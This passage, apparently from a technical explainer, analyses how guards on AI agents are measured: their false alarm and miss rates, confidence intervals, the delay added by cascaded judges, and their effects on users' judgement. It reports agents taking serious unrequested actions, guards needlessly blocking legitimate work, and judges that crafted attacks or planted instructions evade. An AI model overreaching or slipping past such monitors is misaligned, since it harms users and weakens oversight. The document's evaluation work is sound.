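The last two rows differ only because acceptable replies are much more common in the invented example. If 10 per cent of the replies were bad, about half of the flags would be correct at the fixed-test rates. With 2 per cent bad, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent for half of the flags to be correct.

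The guard can still be useful despite these figures. At the fixed-test rates, it would cut bad replies from 20 in 1,000 before the check to fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those it passes. But the live test had nearly 20 false alarms for every real problem. At that rate, if each flag interrupted a person instead of prompting a rewrite, that person would probably learn to ignore the flags.

### Small rates over a long task

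A rate that seems negligible for one action can matter over a long job. If a guard checks n acceptable actions independently and wrongly blocks each with probability f, the chance of at least one wrong block is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent taking 100 actions has a 33 per cent chance of at least one wrong block (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰), assuming false alarms are independent. With the fast filter alone, the rate is 8.5 per cent and the chance rises to 99.99 per cent, with an average of eight or nine wrong blocks. Real false alarms tend to cluster, so at the same average rate more jobs have no wrong blocks and a few have many.

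The formula also helps interpret figures from deployed products. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll software company, the classifier blocks at least one action in about 10 per cent of sessions, and calls this evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent, false alarms alone would produce that share if sessions averaged about 26 checked actions. Somebody would have to examine the blocked actions to find out how many should have been blocked.

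Task completion measures the damage from false alarms more directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated household robot 300 safe tasks with various guards in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. The last column below multiplies the completion rate with no guard (64.8 per cent) by the share of tasks that the guard left alone.

| Guard | Safe tasks wrongly stopped | Tasks completed | Completion if false alarms fell at random |
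|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 3.4% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Llama Guard, reading the plan and an image | 11.7% | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| Llama Guard, reading only the plan | 21.7% | 53.0% | 50.7% |
| EMBGuard, reading only the plan | 31.1% | 45.8% | 44.6% |
| RoboSafe | 91.0% | 11.3% | 5.8% |

The simple multiplication predicts most of the results to within about two points. EMBGuard wrongly stopped 31 per cent of the tasks but reduced completion by only 19 points, probably because the robot would have failed many of those tasks anyway. The agent guarded by RoboSafe completed more tasks than predicted, perhaps because RoboSafe can suggest a corrected action after blocking one.

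RoboSafe checks every action, but the table counts a task as wrongly stopped if the guard intervenes even once. If each task had ten actions, wrongly blocking about 21 per cent of them would interrupt 91 per cent of the tasks. An agent that can retry after a block, as in auto mode, should lose fewer tasks than these figures suggest.

### How precise a small test can be

A measured rate is an estimate, and a 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For k errors in n independent cases, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval, the method Maxwell uses, is

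(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Auto mode's miss rate of 17 per cent corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases. The formula gives 0.196 ± 0.102, so the classifier might let through anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent of overreaching actions. Anthropic would need around 220 such cases to narrow the range to about five points either side of 17 per cent. It says its set is small because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it.

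*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.42 per cent, close to auto mode's 0.4 per cent, but measured it on a much smaller set of harmless cases.

| Measurement | Errors | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, misses | About 9 of 52 | 17% | 9–30% |
| Auto mode, false positives | About 40 of 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.3–0.5% |
| COGNIT-Guard, false positives | 1 of 238 | 0.42% | 0.1–2.3% |
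| Epistemic Guard, false positives in live cases | 13 of 34 | 38% | 24–55% |
| BACGUARD, false positives | 0 of 1,732 | 0% | 0–0.22% |

COGNIT-Guard wrongly flagged 1 of 238 cases, while a conventional machine-learning classifier wrongly flagged 14 of the same cases. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference, so the test is strong evidence that COGNIT-Guard raises fewer false alarms than the classifier on cases of this kind. Its actual false-alarm rate is still uncertain because the test was small.

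Even a score of zero, like BACGUARD's, has an upper limit above zero. When k is 0, the limit simplifies to 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is 0.22 per cent for BACGUARD's 1,732 requests. A traffic generator produced those requests, so the limit applies to simulated users and could be too low for real ones.

Repeated cases can make a test look larger than it is. The 720 attacks on Claude were 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If the runs were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.5 per cent. But an attack that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. If the ten runs of each scenario always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent cases and the limit would be 5 per cent. The true limit lies between these.

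### How the choice of cases changes the result

A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which cases were sampled, so the test cases also need to resemble those the guard will meet. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (September 2026), for example, Zheng and colleagues tested their checks for outdated records on harmless changes as well as dangerous ones.

They compared the version check and the condition check with a stricter check that blocks an action after any change in the system. The table gives the results of their scripted database tests, in which each check made 3,520 decisions. Of these, 1,600 involved a harmless or irrelevant change.

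| What makes the check block | Harmless changes that led to a block | The same blocks as a share of all decisions | Actions safely completed, of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change in the system | 100% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| A new version of the target's entry | 80% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| A required condition no longer holds | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three checks let through an unsafe change of the kinds these tests covered, but the condition check completed about twice as many actions as the version check. If Zheng and colleagues had tested only dangerous changes, all three checks would have looked equally good. Even the condition check couldn't complete 100 per cent of the actions, because in many cases the right response was to block. The completion figures also count cases in which another program had already produced the intended result.

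The version check blocked needlessly in 80 per cent of cases where the change was harmless, or 36.4 per cent of all decisions. Only the first figure is a false positive rate. The second depends on the mix of cases, which the researchers set. In another test, 16 programs altered records while the agents worked. As the share of harmless changes rose from 10 to 70 per cent, needless blocks by the same version check rose from 4.8 to 45.5 per cent of all attempts.

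Miss rates depend just as much on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent stress test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. It found a miss rate of 81.0 per cent, compared with Anthropic's 17 per cent, and attributes the gap to a different workload.

Sorting errors by type helps a company judge how a result will apply to its own work. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which tests a guard against leaks of confidential material through coding agents, sorts 30 errors (13 misses and 17 false alarms) this way. The false alarms included discussions about password replacement that contained no actual password, and sample code with obviously made-up values. The misses included confidential text that was not explicitly marked and was in a language other than Korean, and messages that were sensitive only because of earlier conversation. A company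 that writes security manuals should therefore expect more false alarms than the overall rate suggests, and one that works in several languages should expect more misses.

### Comparing harm in real sessions

Evidence from deployed products comes from real work, but the people who use a guard may differ from those who don't. Such differences may explain part of the gap in Anthropic's figures, which show serious unrequested harm in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

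These are percentages of flagged sessions, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. The announcement doesn't give the share of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in each mode, and the comparison depends on it. Take an invented example with 100,000 sessions in each mode:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
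| Share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Harmful sessions among those flagged | 63 | 72 |

Here auto mode has the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. This reversal happens whenever the systems flag auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. The systems might also miss different kinds of harm in the two modes. The announcement also gives no session counts, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

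Users chose their own mode, so those who turned on auto mode may have had better backups, more experience or safer projects. Or they may have given their agents longer and riskier jobs, which would make the comparison understate auto mode's benefit. The same problem affects Anthropic's figure that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, since productive programmers may be quicker to adopt the feature.

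In manual sessions, users may not have approved each command. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these users had rules broad enough to let almost any code run. Auto mode suspends such rules. If the manual sessions included these users, the comparison is partly between auto mode and no check. That is relevant to how people use the product, but it doesn't show how auto mode compares with careful approval.

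A model graded the flagged sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured severity, with 0 for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live database and 10 for irreversible harm to the whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic counted harm of severity 7 or more in the main comparison and says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

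On the second scale, the grading model must judge whether the user's words cover the action, which is the judgement auto mode's classifier most often gets wrong. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will record the resulting harm as something the user requested, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. Anthropic could check for shared mistakes by having people grade a random sample from both groups without knowing which mode each session used.

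A randomised comparison would randomly assign users to manual approval or auto mode, so that the groups would differ in experience, backups and types of work only by chance. Researchers would then look for harm in all sessions or a random sample, not only in those a safety system had flagged. The study would have to be large because serious harm is presumably rare. If it occurred in 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and auto mode halved that rate, the study would need about 47,000 independent sessions in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A company introducing a new default could get this evidence by randomly choosing which users receive it first.

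## Measuring and limiting the delay

An accurate check can still be too slow to leave switched on. While a layer decides whether the agent may cancel job 812, the command waits, and the job may start running in the meantime, so a slow check can make its own verdict out of date. Four measurements describe the wait:

- the time one check takes
- the time all the checks add to a task
- the time the slowest checks take
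- the time a person takes to answer a question

The time added to a task depends on the number of checks as well as their speed. Zheng and colleagues timed their guard, StepGuard, on the office tasks of AgentDojo, where it checked every tool call. It took 0.60 seconds per call and 2.53 seconds per task. A rival guard, ShieldAgent, took about 50 per cent longer per call, at 0.90 seconds, but more than twice as long per task, at 5.25 seconds, because agents made an average of 5.86 calls with ShieldAgent and 4.22 with StepGuard. Perhaps the agents using ShieldAgent tried more alternatives after being blocked.

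The usual measure of the slowest checks is the 99th percentile, the time within which 99 per cent of checks finish. A job with 40 independent checks has a 33 per cent chance that at least one will take longer (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If the control layer blocked any action whose check had not finished within that time, about a third of such jobs would lose at least one action.

### The average delay of a cascade

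In a cascade, every action goes through the fast check, and some go on to the slow one. If the fast check takes f seconds and the slow one s seconds, and a share e of the actions goes on to the slow check, the mean delay per action is

D = f + e × s.

The slow check alone would take s, so the cascade saves time only if f is less than (1 − e) × s.

Agent-Sentry, which traces where each value in a tool call came from, refers 3.1 per cent of actions to a model judge. Sequeira and colleagues report that the judge takes 1.2 seconds per action and that an average run has two actions, so judging every action would take 2.4 seconds per run. The formula gives 0.031 × 2.4 = 0.074 seconds, plus less than 0.01 seconds for the fast checks. This is close to the published figure of 0.073 seconds, but the match is weak evidence for the formula because the published figure seems to have been calculated the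 same way rather than measured.

The paper's times for whole runs allow a rougher test of the formula. A second version of Agent-Sentry uses hand-written rules as its first layer and refers 31.0 per cent of actions to the judge. The formula predicts that this version will take 0.67 seconds longer per run than the first, but the reported difference is 1.16 seconds (5.46 against 4.30). The comparison these times come from also covers other tasks, where the judge may have more to do. The formula correctly predicts which version is slower, but a team that needs an accurate figure should time its own system.

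Almost no run is also delayed by the average amount. If the two actions in a run are independent, about 94 per cent of runs never reach the judge and are delayed by less than 0.01 seconds, while the other 6 per cent are delayed by at least 1.2 seconds. The share of runs that reach the judge also depends on the task. Agent-Sentry refers 1.0 per cent of a banking agent's actions to the judge but 15.0 per cent of a shopping agent's, so with two independent actions per run, about 28 per cent of shopping runs would reach the judge.

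The median, the time within which half of all checks finish, can hide the delay from the slow check. If fewer than half of the actions go on to the slow check, the median is roughly f, however large s is. It jumps to roughly f + s once more than half do.

### Why the published times don't form a ranking

The fastest guard in this table takes less than a hundredth as long as the slowest.

| Guard | Reported time | What the time covers | Hardware |
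|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Agentic Loops | 12.4 ms (median) | One proposed action | Cloud server with 8 virtual processors |
| Epistemic Guard | 17.9 ms | One turn of the conversation | Ordinary processor |
| Agent-Sentry | 73 ms (calculated mean) | One run, with about two actions | Two RTX PRO 6000 graphics processors |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.15 s | One step | One A40 graphics processor |
| StepGuard | 0.60 s | One tool call | Not stated |
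| Safety Sentry | 1.57 s | One step | One A40 graphics processor |

Safety Sentry is a language model and has to write out its reasons, while Sovereign Agentic Loops makes its comparisons without a language model. He and Yu break down its 12.4 milliseconds into 2.1 for fetching the state of the system, 6.8 for the rules, 2.3 for comparing the model's reason with the measurements, and 1.2 for the log. The 95th percentile was only 21.7 milliseconds.

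StepGuard and Safety Sentry are both language models with about 4 billion parameters. StepGuard wrote an average of 195.5 tokens (words or parts of words) per check, and Safety Sentry wrote 78. Dividing these counts by the time per check gives about 326 tokens per second for StepGuard and about 50 for Safety Sentry. Most of that difference probably comes from the hardware and software running the models, so Safety Sentry might well be faster on the same machine.

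Percentages can mislead too. StepGuard's checks took up 7.24 per cent of the total time for a task. Chen and colleagues report that Safety Sentry adds about 42 per cent, but they divide its 1.57 seconds by the 3.75 seconds that the agent itself needs for a step. Safety Sentry's share of the total 5.32 seconds is 30 per cent. The published figures also imply that the agent in StepGuard's test was slower, needing about 7.7 seconds per call, so the same delay would be a smaller percentage of the total there.

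### What the extra seconds buy

A fair comparison needs the same cases and, as far as possible, the same machine. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) tested several checks on the same 457 malicious and 464 acceptable tool calls, but on different hardware. The malicious calls resulted from planted instructions or poisoned documents. The small entailment model, which tests whether one text supports another, ran on an ordinary processor, the local judges on one graphics processor, and GPT-4o-mini in the cloud. Each cell gives the result for the Chinese originals, then for a machine translation into English.

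| Check | Malicious calls stopped | Acceptable calls blocked | Median time | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small entailment model | 9.6%, 8.1% | 0%, 0% | 0.20 s, 0.26 s | 1.5 s, 1.4 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 95.8%, 94.3% | 27.5%, 29.2% | 0.48 s, 0.50 s | 0.7 s, 0.7 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0%, 97.8% | 37.5%, 37.7% | 0.64 s, 0.72 s | 1.0 s, 1.0 s |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.2%, 98.5% | 9.7%, 20.1% | 0.88 s, 1.16 s | 1.5 s, 1.8 s |
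| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0%, 95.4% | 3.2%, 12.3% | 1.02 s, 1.13 s | 2.9 s, 3.7 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5%, 95.0% | 34.1%, 23.7% | 1.98 s, 2.17 s | 3.2 s, 3.4 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen2.5-14B | 95.6%, 94.7% | 6.0%, 9.7% | 2.66 s, 2.98 s | 4.2 s, 4.6 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 91.9%, 92.6% | 1.9%, 6.7% | 2.78 s, 3.00 s | 4.6 s, 5.4 s |

The entailment model was the fastest and never blocked an acceptable call, but it let through more than nine in ten malicious ones, so it would also be useless as the first stage of a cascade. All five single judges stopped at least 93 per cent of malicious calls. Among the checks that stopped most attacks, the cascade ending with GPT-4o-mini blocked the fewest acceptable calls in both languages. The fully local cascade blocked fewer acceptable calls than any single judge in English, but in Chinese GPT-4o-mini alone blocked fewer still.

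Neither cascade could save time, because its first judge was slower than its second. Both reduced false alarms but added delay. They would be faster in ordinary use than in this test, where half of the calls were attacks and the first judge passed on 65 per cent of the Chinese calls and 59 per cent of the English ones. If only 1 per cent of calls were attacks, the shares passed on, estimated with the formula, would be about 35 and 24 per cent. The median delay would then fall from about 3 seconds to 2, though calls that went on to the second judge would still take about 3.

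Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much time a false alarm wastes. On acceptable Chinese calls, the cascade with GPT-4o-mini takes about 1.98 + 0.341 × 1.02 = 2.33 seconds on average, if we treat the medians as averages. That is 1.3 seconds more than GPT-4o-mini alone. Over 100 calls, the cascade adds 130 seconds and prevents 1.3 false alarms, or about 100 seconds of extra checking per prevented alarm. In English, where GPT-4o-mini alone makes more mistakes, the figure is about 23 seconds. The cascade slows the work down if the agent can respond to a block by trying another command, which may take only five or ten seconds, but it could easily save time if each block brings in a person.

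The accuracy figures have several limitations. GPT-4o-mini wrote the test cases and was also one of the judges, which may have made its own false alarm rate look better. When Ge wrote 30 attacks to evade the judges, the three models he tried stopped only 50 to 63 per cent of them. He calculated the cascades' error rates from the judges' separate verdicts, but he measured the delay by running both stages in sequence.

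In a separate test of the whole system on 100 English calls, the median delay was 0.98 seconds with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. Isolating the action, checking the agent's credentials and writing the log together added about 0.018 seconds. Almost all of the delay came from the judge model, so a team trying to make such a layer faster would do best to start there.

### A task with 40 steps

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to clean up a project, at 3.75 seconds each. The work takes 150 seconds without a guard. If Safety Sentry reviews every step, it adds

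40 × 1.57 = 63 seconds,

and the task takes about three and a half minutes instead of two and a half.

Now suppose that a 0.15-second filter reviews every step first and passes 10 per cent of them to Safety Sentry. The delay falls to

40 × (0.15 + 0.1 × 1.57) = 12 seconds.

The 10 per cent figure is invented, but auto mode's fast filter flags a similar share of acceptable actions. On average, four of the 40 steps would go to the slow check. If the steps are independent, about one task in 24 would have eight or more steps go to the slow check, which adds at least 18 seconds. The filter would stop saving time only if it sent more than 90 per cent of the steps to the slow check.

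The filter also has to catch the dangerous steps. Chen and colleagues measured the 0.15 seconds for Llama Guard 3, which gives a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" without an explanation. In the StepGuard tests, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 26 out of 100 on actions from office tasks with planted instructions, while StepGuard scored 93. F1 falls with both misses and false alarms. On openly harmful tasks, Llama Guard 3 did better, scoring 82 to StepGuard's 75, so it might work as a filter against malicious users but not against hijacked agents.

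Questions to the user can cost much more time than the checks. If the layer asks a person about a share a of the actions and the person takes w seconds to answer, the mean delay per action becomes

D = f + e × s + a × w.

In testing, Safety Sentry asked needless questions on about 5 per cent of acceptable steps, which would mean two questions in 40 such steps. If the user takes more than about half a minute to answer each one, the questions delay the task more than the 63 seconds of checking do. If she is at lunch, they may delay it by an hour. The test included many deliberately difficult actions, so ordinary work should produce fewer needless questions. But a team that makes its guard a second faster may still end up with a slower system if the guard also asks slightly more often.

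### Ways to shorten the wait

A model takes time to write each word, so the simplest way to reduce the delay is to make the judge write less. In Ge's main test, Qwen3.5-9B could write up to 50 tokens, enough for a verdict and a sentence of explanation. When he limited it to 10, its median time on the Chinese calls fell from 1.98 to 0.30 seconds. The share of malicious calls it blocked fell from 96.5 to 96.3 per cent, and the share of acceptable calls it blocked fell from 34.1 to 29.3 per cent.

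With this change, putting Qwen3.5-9B before GPT-4o-mini could save time after all. If 1 per cent of calls were attacks, the average delay would be about 0.30 + 0.30 × 1.02 = 0.61 seconds, compared with 1.02 for GPT-4o-mini alone. Ge did not test this combination.

A verdict without an explanation doesn't help the agent find a safer approach or the user answer a question. The layer can keep most of the time saved by asking for an explanation only after a block. Safety Sentry instead writes its decision before the explanation, so the layer can release an approved action as soon as the decision appears, without waiting for the rest.

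When checks run in parallel, the total delay is the time of the slowest check instead of the sum. If Ge's two judges for the cloud cascade started together, the longest path would take about 2 seconds instead of 3. But every call would then go to the cloud, including the majority of ordinary calls, which the first judge would have settled alone. That costs more money and sends more of the user's data to another company. A layer can also run the action in a sandbox during the check and discard the result if the check blocks it. This works for a software test but not for an email, because nobody can recall an email after it is sent.

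Caching means storing a result for later use. If a coding agent runs the same test command 20 times in an hour, the control layer could reuse its first verdict. But the command may do something different if the agent has since edited the test script. The layer therefore has to discard the verdict whenever anything the check relied on changes, including the script, the user's instructions and the state of the system. Tracking these changes takes work, and missing one can let a dangerous action through.

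Prompt caching is safer because the model still makes a fresh judgement each time. It suits auto mode, whose two stages read almost the same text. But it saves time only on reading the prompt, so it helps little when the judge spends most of its time writing.

Skipping the check for actions that are harmless or easy to undo eliminates the delay on those actions. Ge suggests this for low-risk calls such as reading files, and auto mode already does it. If half of the 40 steps qualified, Safety Sentry would add about 31 seconds instead of 63. But the layer could then miss the early steps of a leak, which may begin with reading an ordinary file. It would also depend on the judgment of whoever wrote the list of reversible actions.

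An epistemic guard can check an answer as it streams, so the user receives each part as soon as the guard has checked it. Suppose the model takes one second to write each of ten sentences and the guard takes half a second to check one. The user can read the first sentence after 1.5 seconds. If the guard waited for the whole answer, the user would see nothing for at least 10.5 seconds.

Checking each sentence as it streams reduces the delay, but the guard has to judge it without knowing what follows. Until the model finishes, the guard can't tell whether the answer will mention that cancelling job 807 erases the temporary files. By then, the researcher may have read "Cancelling job 807 frees its machines at once" and acted on it. A layer could stream ordinary explanations but hold back any answer about an irreversible action until the model has finished writing it. Tool calls gain much less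 from early checking, because the last argument may extend a deletion from the local branches to the shared ones.

### When a check speeds up the work

A layer that replaces approval prompts can shorten a task even though each check takes time. Suppose the programmer would otherwise approve 30 of the 40 steps, and each approval takes her ten seconds. The approvals would add five minutes, compared with 12 seconds for the filter and the slow check. The difference is greater if she leaves her desk, because an agent that needs approval stops at the first prompt. She could answer each prompt in a second or two, but then she would hardly be reading them.

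The layer makes it more reasonable to switch off the approval prompts. It is faster than manual approval but slower than having no check at all, and a fair account of its speed should include both comparisons.

Anthropic reports about 25 per cent more pull requests among auto mode users. Time saved on prompts could explain this, but the figure is only a correlation, and these users may also be more willing to run several agents at once. The number of pull requests is also an imperfect measure of output, because they vary in size and an agent that works without interruption might split the same work into more of them.

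The change of default in August 2026 offers a better test. Anthropic could compare each user's output before and after the change, both on plans where auto mode became the default and on plans where it did not. It would also need to count how many of the changes teams kept, since a team gains nothing from a pull request it soon reverts.

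## Measuring what the layer does to the user's judgement and freedom

A guard can make few mistakes and add little delay but still leave its users less able to judge or direct the work. A team has to measure these effects separately, because the guard's log doesn't record them.

User freedom has three parts, each of which needs its own measure.

| Part of user freedom | Possible measure | Example |
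|---|---|---|
| Getting legitimate requests done | Share of a fixed set of legitimate requests that users complete with and without the layer, and the extra time it takes | A programmer wants to delete four branches she created |
| Judging the result for oneself | Share of correct results and of deliberately faulty ones that users accept | The agent's list of her branches includes a colleague's |
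| Seeing, changing or overriding the rules | Share of users who can find the rule that stopped a request and get an exception, and how long that takes | She discovers that an administrator has banned all deletions |

For the first measure, as in any test of a guard, someone other than the author of the rules should decide which cases are legitimate. The set of requests has to be fixed because people stop asking for things the layer has refused. If the programmer stops asking to delete branches, the completion rate in the log will rise even though she can do less.

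Like a test of a guard, the second measure needs correct results as well as faulty ones. Adding the three measures into a single score would be a mistake, because a layer could finish more of its users' requests while the users became worse at noticing its errors, and the total might not change.

### Feeling understood and checking less

Clarifying questions can help with the first part of freedom and harm the second. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested these questions on 180 people in *Is That Clear?*. Half received an assistant's recommendation straight away, and the other half answered two questions first.

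Each person worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, planning a trip to New York or renting an apartment. Every decision had three parts, each combining a stated requirement with an unstated preference. In the smart lock decision, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but the request left open whether the user would install it herself. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts.

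The researchers assembled the answers from prepared paragraphs. One of the three answers met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. The faulty answers still followed participants' stated preferences. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock herself might get a plan for doing so, but with a lock that took two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the fault by comparing the answer with the list of requirements, but in a pilot, only 6 of 21 people identified a fault of this kind.

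| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers in which the participant named the fault | 38% | 30% |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (paraphrased), out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

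All these differences were statistically significant except the one in naming faults. If the questions had no effect on naming faults, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 14 per cent of the time. Participants' general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly either.

The questions made people more likely to accept both correct and faulty answers. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so the experiment doesn't show that people became worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. Without questions, the assistant picked preferences at random, and participants asked for a different option to suit their taste in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent after questions. Some people in the group without questions therefore sent back a faulty answer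 without mentioning its fault.

The evidence that people checked less carefully comes mainly from the review times and from a comparison within the group that answered questions. People in that group spent less time reviewing even correct answers, although they may have read faster because the questions had introduced them to the topic. They accepted 60 per cent of the faulty answers when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 per cent when it was in the remaining part. They named 23 per cent of the faults in the parts it had asked about and 37 per cent of the others.

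The 43 per cent is close to the 39 per cent in the group without questions, so nearly all the extra acceptance of faulty answers came from the topics the assistant had raised. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may have felt a topic was settled once they had discussed it, or that a paragraph matching their stated preference may have looked right at a glance. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every question led to a more personal answer.

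These figures give a rough test of whether questions are worthwhile. If people accept 52 per cent of faulty answers instead of 39, they will accept fewer in total only if the questions reduce the number of faulty answers by more than a quarter (1 − 39/52 = 0.25). Questions about preferences could easily prevent more than a quarter of the answers that don't suit the user's taste, but they have no obvious effect on whether the assistant keeps to a deadline the user has already stated.

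The layer should therefore check the stated requirements itself, using the record of the user's intent. Zheng and colleagues recommend extra checks on the topics the assistant has asked about, where users are likely to look least closely. They also suggest showing which requirements the system has checked and which parts it has only personalised. Marking a whole topic as "covered" could make people check it even less.

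The decisions were imaginary, so participants didn't have to live in the apartment or pay for the lock. People might examine an answer more carefully with their own money at stake, or less carefully if faults were rarer than in this experiment, where two in three answers had one.

### The dispute over deliberate friction

Designers can respond to careless acceptance by adding deliberate friction, which is extra effort or delay meant to make people think. For example, a chatbot might ask for the user's own opinion before giving its answer. Supporters believe this protects independent judgement, while critics object that it overrides people's choice of how to work.

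Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, argue that a fluent, finished answer makes people feel the matter is settled, so they stop checking. They expect explanations to make this worse, because a coherent explanation is also satisfying. They propose instead that several AI agents, including a devil's advocate, present conflicting arguments and leave the user to decide. They distinguish the effort of weighing these arguments from the effort of using a slow or cluttered interface, which doesn't help anyone think about the question.

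Their paper's data come from an automated classification of 1,223 research papers, not from a test of whether people judge better this way. In early 2026, the classification put 67.3 per cent of them in the category of making AI easier to use and 13.1 per cent in that of defending human judgement. These shares may reflect what researchers find interesting, but they aren't evidence that users are losing their judgement.

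*Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for slowing the assistant down. People often begin a task without a settled goal and discover what they want by trying things out. If a user asks for an essay and receives a finished one, the assistant has made choices about argument and tone that the user hadn't yet considered. A clarifying question may not help because they don't have an answer yet. The paper proposes that the system estimate how far the user's thinking has progressed, offer questions and possible angles at first, and write a draft only later.

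They describe the trade-off as minimising

E[M] + λC,

where E[M] is the expected harm from a response that doesn't suit the user's situation, C is the burden of gathering more information from her, and λ is the weight given to that burden. This resembles the calculation of what a clarifying question is worth. But Jo and colleagues leave the choice of λ to the developer, and this is what critics of friction would dispute. A student and a busy engineer could send the same request and want very different values of λ. The paper acknowledges the danger of paternalism and calls for long-term studies to find the right balance.

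A third argument concerns skills. Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, define epistemic agency as the capacity to start, monitor, check and take responsibility for one's own production of knowledge. They see little harm in handing over routine work such as formatting, but worry about handing over the reasoning a person is trying to learn. They cite randomised trials by Liu and others in which people performed better with AI help, but afterwards did worse on their own and gave up more often. Those who mainly asked for solutions did worse than on their pretest, while those who mainly asked for hints improved. The two groups started at the same level, but people chose how to use the AI, so differences in motivation could explain some of the gap between them.

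On the other side, *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) argues for presuming that users are competent. The paper is about institutions that correct people for treating AI systems as humanlike, but much of its argument also applies to compulsory friction. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that some users, including children and people in crisis, face real harm. But they argue that an institution that overrides people's understanding of their own experience must give adequate grounds, act openly and remain willing to be corrected.

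Bye and Kuhlmann also point out that a uniform rule can be hardest on people who think or communicate in unusual ways. A compulsory writing step, for instance, would probably burden a dyslexic user far more than a fluent writer. Jo and colleagues include a simpler objection among the alternatives to their view, which is that people prefer short prompts and quick responses, so they may abandon a tool that makes them work.

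The two sides mostly agree that people sometimes rely on AI too much. They disagree about whose standard should define "too much" and whether users may decline the friction meant to prevent it. The answer should depend on whom the friction protects. A confirmation before an agent deletes a colleague's branch protects the colleague, so the programmer's wish to work faster isn't enough reason to skip it. A compulsory pause before the programmer reads a summary protects only the programmer, so it needs a much better justification.

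Jo and colleagues propose a measure that could narrow the dispute. They define false satisfaction as the fall in a user's satisfaction between the end of a task and some later time. If a student rates an AI-written essay 6 out of 7 on the day and 4 after failing to explain it in class, her false satisfaction is 2. The measure compares her own two ratings, so it doesn't depend on the designer's idea of what is good for her. But researchers must contact users again to calculate it, and such follow-up data are rare.

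### What happens when people have to make an effort

Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, measured both reliance on AI and people's experience of friction. Their 398 participants wrote an essay about the four-day working week. One group had no AI help, and another had an ordinary chatbot from the start. A third group had an assistant that would discuss the subject from the start but write text only after the participant had stated a position and argued for it. A fourth group had the same assistant, but it would write text after a delay copied from someone in the third group, regardless of what its own user had done by then.

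Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages without AI help. Half the passages contained planted errors, either in the evidence or in the reasoning.

| | Chatbot from the start | Writing help after an argument | Writing help after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the final essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Average number of prompts | 3.35 | 7.70 | 5.40 |
| Average time writing | 23.3 min | 28.0 min | 27.6 min |
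| Average time judging passages | 22.2 min | 17.4 min | 20.3 min |
| Planted errors that people found and classified correctly | 38% | 44% | 45% |

Participants who had to present an argument copied much less than those with the ordinary chatbot, and both groups spent almost exactly the same total time on the two tasks. Those who had to present an argument reported more effort, averaging 5.15 out of 7 compared with 4.47. But their ratings of control, satisfaction, ownership and disruption didn't differ significantly from the other group's. On these measures, people seem to have accepted the friction fairly easily.

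The evidence that it improved their judgement is weaker. Overall accuracy on the passages was between 62 and 66 per cent in all four groups, with no significant differences. The difference between 38 and 44 per cent was not significant either. Participants who had presented an argument correctly classified 90 per cent of the errors they found, compared with 78 per cent for those with the ordinary chatbot. They also judged the passages faster without losing accuracy. Su and colleagues suggest that these participants had already done some of the necessary thinking while writing.

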